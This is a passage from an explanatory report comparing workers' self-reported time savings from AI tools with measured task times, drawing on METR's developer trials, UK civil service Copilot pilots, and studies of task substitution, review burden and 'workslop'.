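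Changes in stigma can also create a false trend. Imas expects the shame around AI to fade as people work out where its use is appropriate, as it did with calculators. If the share of workers using AI stayed at 60%, but the share of those users willing to say so rose from 75% to 90%, reported use would rise from 45% to 54%. Gallup's figure rose by almost as much in the year to August 2026, from 45% to 53%. There is no evidence that workers became that much more candid in a year. At least some of the increase is probably real, but repeating the same direct question cannot show how much.

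## What happens when reported gains are checked against measured time?

Researchers can test self-reports by comparing people's estimates of how much time AI saved them with measured times for the same kind of work. Few studies have done this. In the best known, a trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Twenty percent faster, or 19% slower?

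Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, access to AI could not affect which tasks counted.

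The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They recorded how long each one took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had affected their time. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
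| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Recorded times | 19% more (interval: 2% to 39% more) |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they took 80 minutes with it, but they took 119. If a developer spent a 40-hour week on such tasks with AI and then answered a survey, she would say the work would have taken 50 hours without AI, a saving of 10 hours. Based on the recorded times, it would have taken about 34 hours, so AI added about six hours to her work.

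The recorded times are self-reports too, but they are much easier to get right than an estimate of time saved. The developers only had to note how long a task had just taken, without imagining how long it would have taken otherwise. They also recorded their screens, which let the researchers check the reported times.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were also large and complex, and AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd line of code had to stay. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and when they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

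The fifth explanation is the developers' own optimism about AI, which may have caused some of the slowdown. They were free to work without AI, so if they had noticed it slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and the average effect should have been close to zero. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used AI in about 84% of the tasks where they could.

Another possible explanation is that the developers did more work on the tasks where they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time on those tasks. If the extra code was useful, AI might have saved time compared with writing all of it by hand, and the developers' estimates would be less wrong than they look. However, the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against this explanation.

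The trial was small and its setting unusual. Some developers said they had overused AI because they were in an experiment, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also tested AI tools from the first half of 2025, which newer ones have long since surpassed. We can't tell from it whether AI slows developers down in late 2026, but AI probably doesn't.

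The misjudgement is a separate finding from the slowdown and is less sensitive to chance. At the favourable end of the interval, AI made tasks take only 2% longer, which is close to no effect, but an estimate of 20% less time would still be wrong by 22 percentage points.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and recorded times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, and after around 30 hours of work each, their estimate of its effect had moved only from 24% to 20%.

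Knowing about this result may change how people answer. METR (2026) suspects that this is why its own staff gave the lowest estimates in its survey of technical workers.

### Predictions for very small tasks

Yu and colleagues, whose experiments showed that people overlook the time it takes to write a prompt, found a similar error among the general public. Their three studies, with 2,691 American adults, used 12 types of task, each with an easy and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. All the tasks took less than five minutes.

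For the main comparison, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without AI. Another 1,001 did the tasks while a hidden timer ran. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Effort was rated on a seven-point scale.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
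| Time saved | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort without AI | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People overestimated how much time AI would save because they expected to work faster with it than they did. They also overestimated how much effort it would save, because they expected the tasks to be harder without it than they were. They were less optimistic about human help, predicting that help from a highly intelligent person would save only 11 seconds.

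AI made people slower on the easy tasks, which took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without. The easy and harder versions carried about equal weight, so the averages imply that the harder ones took about 102 seconds with AI and 127 without. AI therefore saved a useful amount of time once a task was long enough to justify writing a prompt, but people overestimated the saving on both kinds of task.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a closely related study of 1,237 people, also found that participants expected AI to be faster when measured times did not differ.

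In the third study by Yu and colleagues, a little experience with AI made people less likely to recognise that working alone was faster. They also used AI for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% among those who had started alone.

That experience lasted only minutes, so it is weak evidence about someone who has worked with AI every day for two years. The 56-second figure is also a prediction, whereas workers in surveys judge work they have already done. METR's trial is a better guide to those judgments because its developers did the work and then judged it.

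### A large gain that people underestimated

An older experiment suggests the opposite. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server. They randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant that the BNY Mellon engineers later used. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, depending on speed. The clock started when a programmer received the files and stopped when the program passed all 12 tests.

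Among programmers who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. Copilot users estimated that it had made them only 35% more productive, which Peng and colleagues call an underestimate.

Participants may have underestimated their gain by even more than the gap between their 35% estimate and the measured 56% suggests, because a rise in productivity is not the same measure as a cut in time. Someone who is 35% more productive finishes the same task in 26% less time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.35), while someone who takes 56% less time is about 126% more productive. We don't know which measure the participants had in mind. The measured gain is also uncertain, with an interval from 21% to 89% less time, so their estimates could still have been about right.

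These estimates are hard to accept as evidence because the control group gave the same average. Its members hadn't used Copilot for the task, but had watched a one-minute video about it and guessed how much it would have helped them. Since people who had used the tool for an hour gave no higher an estimate, the answers probably reflect what people expect from AI more than what it did for them.

The developers in METR's trial likewise estimated almost the same time saving before and after using AI. Expectations could also help explain why the reported saving per user in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) has hardly changed since 2024, even though the tools have improved a lot. This explanation is a guess, because it rests mainly on two experiments with programmers.

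Copilot users seem to have noticed that the tool was useful without being able to judge how much time it saved. Asked for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about the product's release, they said $27 on average, compared with $17 in the control group.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a small, self-contained program suited the tool well. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews the evidence on AI coding and notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain, but that the experiment's figure became the most repeated in the literature it covers.

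The two programming trials show that self-reports can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. METR's developers were too optimistic by 39 percentage points. Subtracting 39 points from the estimate of Peng's Copilot users would imply a small loss, when their actual gain was one of the largest ever measured.

### Twenty-six minutes a day in the British civil service

Governments have run much larger trials with weaker measurements. From September to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is nearly 6% of a 7.5-hour day, close to the 5.5% that American users report in the RPS.

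The 26 minutes come from a questionnaire that 7,115 users answered towards the end of the trial. They chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the middle of each range, except the highest, which it counted as 60 minutes. As in other surveys, the scale had no option for people the tool had slowed down, and it capped the largest savings.

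One of the participating departments, the Department for Business and Trade, collected more detailed data for *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary for a week, listing every use of Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought the task would have taken without it. The 300 usable diaries covered 1,424 tasks.

The department also asked whether people had used Copilot's output, and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If either answer was no, it counted the time spent as a loss. Dana's interactive chart, from the first section, took her three hours with AI and would have taken nine without. Her diary would first show a saving of six hours, and after this adjustment a loss of three.

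With the adjustment, the average saving per task fell from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, and from 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour for generating images. Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of times people recorded it gives a total weekly saving per participant of about 4.7 hours without the adjustment and 2.0 hours with it.

Two hours a week is 24 minutes a day, almost the same as the 26 minutes for the whole government. But the similarity doesn't confirm the government figure, because both depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. The adjustment is also rather harsh, since it treats all new work as worthless. Only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and most of them had volunteered for the pilot.

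The department knew that the diaries might be biased, so it also timed six people working with Copilot and five working without it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Saving per task in the diaries, adjusted | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
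| Presentation slides | None | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Both the diaries and the measured times show that Copilot saved a lot of time on summarising reports, although the diary figure is for research summaries, the closest category. They conflict for data analysis, where people with Copilot were slower when timed and also less accurate.

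The department describes the savings on emails as similar in both sources, but the 12 minutes reported in the diary is far more than the 13 seconds measured in the test, and longer than the whole observed task. Emails at work may take longer than those in the test. Diary participants also had to give times in hours, which makes it easy to round a saving of a few minutes up to a quarter of an hour.

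However, these comparisons involved only 11 people, so they prove very little. One skilled Excel user in the group without Copilot could have reversed the result for data analysis. The department treats the comparisons only as a supplement to the diaries.

The department's evaluation also found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. The department says that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on the question, so these findings don't rule out an improvement.

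Usage data give another reason for caution. The department's licence holders performed an average of 72 actions with Copilot in 63 working days, or about 1.1 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save 23 minutes for the daily saving to reach 26 minutes. Respondents to the government-wide survey probably used Copilot more, since 39% of them said they used it several times a day. If so, 26 minutes would be too high an estimate for the average licence holder.

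The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, the department estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group makes the estimate more credible, but staff volunteered or were nominated for licences rather than receiving them at random, and nobody timed their work. Differences between the departments may also help explain why this estimate is lower than the 26 minutes. No one has yet properly tested either figure against measured time.

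### Trials that did not ask

Many experiments could have tested self-reports with almost no extra effort but did not. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, September 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. All had to make the same three changes to the design of a social media app, and half could use Figma Make, an AI tool that edits designs in response to written instructions. Moderators timed each task.

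Among participants who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Product managers gained far more than designers, whose overall gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. The tool also helped more people finish, raising the share of product managers who completed the hardest task by 38 percentage points. The measured time saving is therefore probably too low, because the managers who finished without AI were likely the most skilled.

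Stewart and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the tool, asked participants how easy the tasks were and how good their designs were, but report no estimates of time saved. Their results still bear on the idea that people mistake ease for speed, because in this trial how easy people found the tasks would have been a fairly good guide to which group had saved time. Product managers found the tasks much easier with AI and were much faster, while designers found them no easier and gained little.

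*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, concludes that results based on perceptions are more positive than objective ones, as one would expect if people overestimate their gains. But the review mostly compares different studies, with different tools and tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that collects both self-reports and measured times from the same people.

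Reports and records can also agree. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had increased their productivity. Logs showed that the number of characters AI users typed rose by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. This supports the direction of the reports but not their size, because characters typed don't measure how much work got done.

### What the clock leaves out

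Measured time is not a perfect standard either, because a worker can save time by checking less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes this with a simple model, in which a worker looks for errors in something AI has written. The longer she looks, the more she finds, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. If she believes that AI makes errors *m* times less often than it really does, she stops too early and loses, on balance:

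loss = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose κ is 10 minutes and the worker thinks AI makes half as many errors as it does, so *m* is 2. She spends 6.9 minutes (10 × ln 2) less on checking than she should, but the extra errors she misses set her back the equivalent of 10 minutes later. Overall, she is 3.1 minutes worse off, although a stopwatch would show a gain of 6.9 minutes.

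The slides in the Department for Business and Trade's test may be a real example. People with Copilot made them almost eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for slides made without it. METR's trial is less open to this objection because another developer usually reviewed the code and the recorded times included any corrections.

### Developers who won't work without AI

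*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat its trial with newer tools. The second trial started in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. The design was much the same, but many developers now used AI agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task on their own for some time.

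METR reports the results as negative "speedups", so that "−18%" means tasks took 18% less time:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain the apparent gains. But METR (2026) thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing the developers and tasks that AI would help most.

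Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, in case the coin flip ruled out AI.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. If AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, her true average saving is 27%. But if she holds back the four tasks where AI helps most and submits only the other six to the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully it records the times.

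This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most, which the first trial gives reason to doubt. If they can't, holding back the tasks that seem most promising would not bias the result. TFD (2026) checked this assumption against METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. So developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help.

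TFD also roughly estimated what the trial had missed. Across all tasks in the data, AI cut the time by about 6%. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and their gains were near the top of what the trial observed, the figure would rise to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that lead to a high result, including the one-hour threshold, and does not present 20% as a best guess. Still, no reanalysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted. If AI cut some of those tasks from 20 hours to two, 20% could be too low.

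Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI were too easy for a fair comparison, which would again make AI look less useful than it was.

AI agents also make it unclear what to time. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends 20 minutes on instructions and checks, and the agent works alone for 40 minutes while she starts on something else. AI would appear to make the task take 20% longer if she records all 60 minutes, but 60% less time if she records only her own 20. Some developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time for this reason.

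The second trial is therefore weak evidence of how large the gains were in late 2025, and even weaker evidence of whether developers still misjudged them. METR mentions that some developers reported very high gains, but without a reliable measurement nobody can tell whether these reports were exaggerated.

### Other ways to run the test

METR is considering several alternatives, the simplest of which is a shorter, better-paid experiment. A developer who would refuse to give up AI for months might agree to a few days without it at $150 an hour or more. This should reduce selection bias, but higher pay won't help much with tasks that are almost impossible without AI, and a few days may not include many long projects.

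Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then hold back a particular task to keep it from being randomised. But working entirely without AI would be even less attractive, so more developers might refuse to join. The results would also be less precise, because some developers are much faster than others. If their average times typically differed from the mean by 50%, a trial with 57 developers would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, too wide to detect most of the gains discussed here.

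Researchers can also give everybody the same task, as Peng and colleagues did. Participants then can't choose tasks that suit AI, and the researchers can judge all results by the same standard. But one task may not represent real work, and when an outsider sets it, participants lack the familiarity with the project that seems to have mattered so much in METR's first trial.

The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

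Comparing two AI models avoids the problem of developers who refuse to give up AI, and it can show how quickly the tools are improving. But it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast as working alone if Opus 4.6 had doubled their speed, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had not helped at all. The pilot's results don't show which case is true, so they can't be used to check a worker's claim about how long the task would have taken without AI.

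The remaining options don't require an experiment on people. METR could study records of how developers use AI, which are plentiful and come from real work, but they don't show what would have happened without AI. Epoch AI had language models estimate this from engineers' code and took the median of their answers to reduce noise, but the estimates are still guesses, made by models instead of people. Tests of what AI agents can do alone avoid this problem, but they don't measure how much time a person saves by working with one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests are also getting harder to run well.

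METR also plans to keep using questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time, and hopes that carefully chosen questions can still produce useful answers. But without new trials that both ask and time the same people, the evidence on how far to trust those answers will still come from earlier trials of tools that hardly anyone uses any more.

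## Why can a correct report of time saved overstate the value of the work?

AI saved Dana, the analyst from the earlier examples, six hours when she made her interactive chart in three hours instead of nine. But the meeting would have gone just as well without the chart, so the hours saved are a poor measure of what AI is worth to her employer.

She made the chart only because AI had made charts quick to produce. This is task substitution, a shift of working time towards tasks that AI has made faster. It is often sensible, but it means that when a survey asks how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, the question covers tasks that people would not have chosen without AI.

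### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In a note from May 2026, METR separates three measures of the gain from AI. The speed gain on old tasks is how many times faster AI lets people do the tasks that made up a typical day before they had it. The speed gain on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks they choose now that they have AI, including those they still do without it. The value gain is how many times more valuable their total output is for the same working time.

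METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing documents and code changes that each take her an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she goes from four of each a day to four documents and eight code changes. METR assumes, for illustration, that the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes.

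| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks (4 documents, 4 code changes) | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| Value of the day's output | √(4 × 4) = 4 | √(4 × 8) = 5.66 | 41% |
| Speed on new tasks (4 documents, 8 code changes) | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

The value gain must lie between the two speed gains. With AI, the engineer could have kept her old mix of tasks and done a third more of everything, for 33% more value. She preferred four documents and eight code changes, so that day must be worth at least as much. Without AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new workload in eight hours. She preferred four documents and four code changes, so her old day was worth at least two-thirds of her new one, which limits the gain to 50%.

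Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove this for any number of tasks. They assume that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The reasoning comes from price index theory, where economists have long used it to bound the effect of price changes on the cost of living.

Within the range, the value gain depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If every code change were useless without a document to explain it, the engineer would write 5.33 of each, and all three measures would be 33%. If documents and code changes were interchangeable, she would stop writing documents, produce 16 code changes and double her output.

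The range widens quickly as AI improves. Suppose a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer's most valuable day, by the same formula, goes from four documents and 0.8 of a code change to four of each. She is 67% faster on her old mix of tasks and 200% faster on her new mix, while the value of her work rises by 124%.

The Census Bureau and the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) both ask about the work people did with AI available, so they measure the speed gain on the new mix of tasks. In the fivefold example, the engineer would truthfully say that her eight-hour day would have taken 16 more hours without AI. Her output is worth 2.24 times as much as before, but a reader might conclude that she now does the work of three people. METR thinks the tasks in its own timed trials lay between the old mix and the new one, which makes those results hard to interpret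 too.

### Tasks nobody would have paid for

The gap between time saved and the value of the work is largest for Cadillac tasks such as Dana's chart. One of the two economists who wrote *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a new model could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had made building apps easier, but not enough for him to bother.

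His earlier reluctance limits how much the apps can be worth to him. Suppose an app would take 100 hours to build by hand, 20 hours with the earlier tools and one hour now. He didn't think the app was worth 20 hours of work, so getting it for one hour leaves him less than 19 hours better off. But if someone asked how much time AI had saved him, the correct answer would be 99 hours.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) offers a little evidence on how common such work is. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of finished work and judged that 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. On the most pessimistic assumption, that they had no value, a fourfold speed gain would shrink to roughly twofold (4 × 0.53). Eight pieces of work by one person can't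 show what is typical.

### When the ordering fails

The value gain can fall outside the range if people allocate their time badly. Suppose the engineer spends seven hours on code changes and one on documents because her manager counts code changes. She produces 14 code changes and one document, worth √14, or 3.74, compared with 4 before AI. Her speed gain is still 33% on the old mix of tasks and is 88% on the new mix, but the value of her work has fallen by 6%. Developers describe similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), saying that performance reviews may favour numerical targets, such as merging three code changes a week.

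People may also misjudge where AI helps, as the developers in METR's first timed trial did. If the engineer wrongly believed that AI sped up documents, she might write six documents and four code changes. AI would speed up her new tasks by only 25%, less than the old ones, and her output would be worth 22% more.

The ordering can also fail for innocent reasons. A worker may spend months practising with a tool that slows her down now but will help later. Her employer may also have little use for more work, so that doubling her output would not double its value. If value were the fourth root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, the gain in METR's first example would be 19%, well below either speed gain.

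### Asking about value directly

Because of this problem, METR asked about value as well as speed when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* lists the three questions about value. The first asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The second asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The third asked what fraction of their current value respondents could produce if AI became unavailable.

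The median respondent reported a threefold speed gain, while the median answers to the questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of those value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

The survey's figure for 2025 is somewhat suspect because it is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial expected at the time. They forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24% (1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32), but their recorded times showed a slowdown. Nobody timed the survey respondents, though they were different people doing different work, so their memories could still be right.

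The sample also limits what the results can show. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR found respondents through the code-hosting site GitHub, university directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts. It paid around 70% of participants an average of $200 each, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. According to the Financial Times, those who spent less time coding reported smaller gains, so the gains would probably be smaller in most other jobs.

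METR checked whether the answers were consistent. It gave each response points for oddities, such as working hours that added up to an impossible total, and removed 10 of the 359 responses. Correlations between the value questions were moderate. The filter's strictness hardly affected most results, but the threefold speed gain was sensitive to it. Such checks can catch careless answers but not a consistent overestimate.

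METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value than respondents reported. By its arithmetic, an academic who spends a tenth of her week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI has a speed gain of 3.9 times for the whole week (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly matters. Respondents may have kept thinking about time when they tried to answer questions about value, which could explain the small gap.

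A data columnist at the Financial Times who tried the questions guessed that last month's work would have taken an extra week without AI, but added that two of those five days went on extras that readers may not have missed. In a month of 20 working days, the full week is a gain of about 25%, which falls to 15% without the extras.

METR's own staff may have given low estimates because knowing about the earlier trial made them more realistic, or because it made them overcorrect. They may also do work that AI helps less with, or be less free to switch to tasks where it helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't distinguish between them.

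METR also reviewed the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because what they wrote about AI did not match what it knew of the tools. One person seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or volume rather than greater value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. Seven extreme answers barely affect the median of 349 responses, so the review casts doubt on the most extreme claims rather than the typical ones.

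METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI, and the median answer was 29% of a month's salary. That is compatible with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. An AI model guessed the salaries, and some people offered more than they earned. Employers also receive much of the benefit of a worker's extra output, so the worker may not be willing to pay for all of it.

### Letting a model estimate the time

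Time savings can also be estimated without asking workers. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude, the company's chatbot, read 100,000 of its conversations with users. For each one, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had actually spent. By its estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%.

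Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to tasks in the O*NET occupational database and weighted each task by its share of national wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. In METR's summary, the tasks that did appear make up about 11% of the total:

gain in output ≈ 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18

That is about 18%, or 1.8% a year if the whole economy takes ten years to adopt AI. METR rounds it to 17%. Anthropic presents it as an illustration of what 2025 AI models could do, not as a forecast.

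The logarithm allows for some task substitution, because it assumes that people do more of a task as it gets faster and keep spending the same share of their time on it. In METR's first example, the engineer spends half her time on code changes, which become twice as fast. The formula gives a logarithmic gain of 0.5 × ln 2, which converts to 41%, exactly the value gain. So the method can give the right answer if its inputs are right.

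METR objects that the fivefold gain probably doesn't apply to the whole 11%. O*NET tasks are broad. One covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements, while a typical chat might ask for a memo based on some notes. Suppose Dana spends ten hours a month on letters and memos. She spends nine hours on delicate ones that she writes herself and one hour on routine ones that a chatbot lets her finish five times as fast. Only the routine ones appear in the chats, so the method would assume that AI could cut the ten hours to two. The chatbot actually cuts them to nine hours and 12 minutes.

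Dana might then fill the spare 48 minutes with more routine memos that nobody needs. She would still spend ten hours a month on documents, and her chats would still show a fivefold speed gain, but her work would be worth little more than before. METR concludes that an enormous speed gain in the chats is compatible with a tiny gain in value.

Claude's estimates are also uncertain. Tamkin and McCrory tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although Claude saw only a title and a description. Claude tended to overestimate the time for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones. The test covered only how long tasks take, and nobody has checked the estimates of time saved against measurements.

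METR tried a similar method on 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. Estimated speed gains ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Every staff member who estimated their own gain gave a figure lower than the model's. METR treats the model's figures as a soft upper limit, partly because people don't use Claude Code all day.

### Checking, and work passed to others

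The record of a chat also doesn't show what happens after the chat ends. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates do not fully count the time people spend checking and improving Claude's work outside the chat. A worker surveyed soon after finishing a draft may leave out this time too, and may never learn how much extra work the draft made for the people who received it.

*Counting the Bandages* describes how much review and rework can reduce the time saved in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from professional jobs. OpenAI announced that AI could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviewed every result and redid those that failed, work with GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Newer models fail less often, but even a perfect one could not have exceeded 3.6 times in that setup, because the review takes time.

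People can save time by not checking the AI's work, but somebody else may then have to deal with the errors. Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks. It saves 1,800 minutes over those hundred tasks, so it is worthwhile only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix on average. The person who did the task can report the 18 minutes saved but may not know how long the errors took to fix.

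In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9% of respondents described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One respondent complained about colleagues who send AI-written documents with a note asking the reader to verify them.

The best-known figures on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, are easy to exaggerate. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% of 1,150 American desk workers had received workslop in the past month. Each case took about two hours to resolve, at a monthly cost of $186 per employee. But recipients said this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI, according to AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*. Fortune (2025) indicates that the $186 is based on time spent and salaries. If it counts the full two hours, the extra cost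 due to AI is nearer $31. BetterUp sells workplace coaching, and the recipients were guessing what would have happened without AI, just as AI users do when they report savings.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports a survey of staff at the software company JetBrains. Technical staff who used coding agents said the agents saved them a median of ten hours a week. In answer to a separate question, 55% of staff said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The ten-hour figure does not include this time. Team leads were more likely than others to receive such material (73% compared with 50%) but reported no greater benefit from AI, so the savings and the extra work were not spread across staff in the same way.

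Programmers usually have to review one another's code before it goes into a product, which makes this burden easier to see. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-written code, while 22% found it easier. Similarly, 49% said programmers were unable to explain their own code more often than before, while 26% said this happened less often. Most developers who used AI to review code thought it made them faster, but they found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't use it.

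These are opinions, but some records are consistent with them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output. Code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and average review time rose by about 12% when developers adopted AI. Review time may include time that code spent waiting, so reviewers may not have done 12% more work on each change. But with twice as many changes to review, their workload would have doubled even if each review had taken the same time as before.

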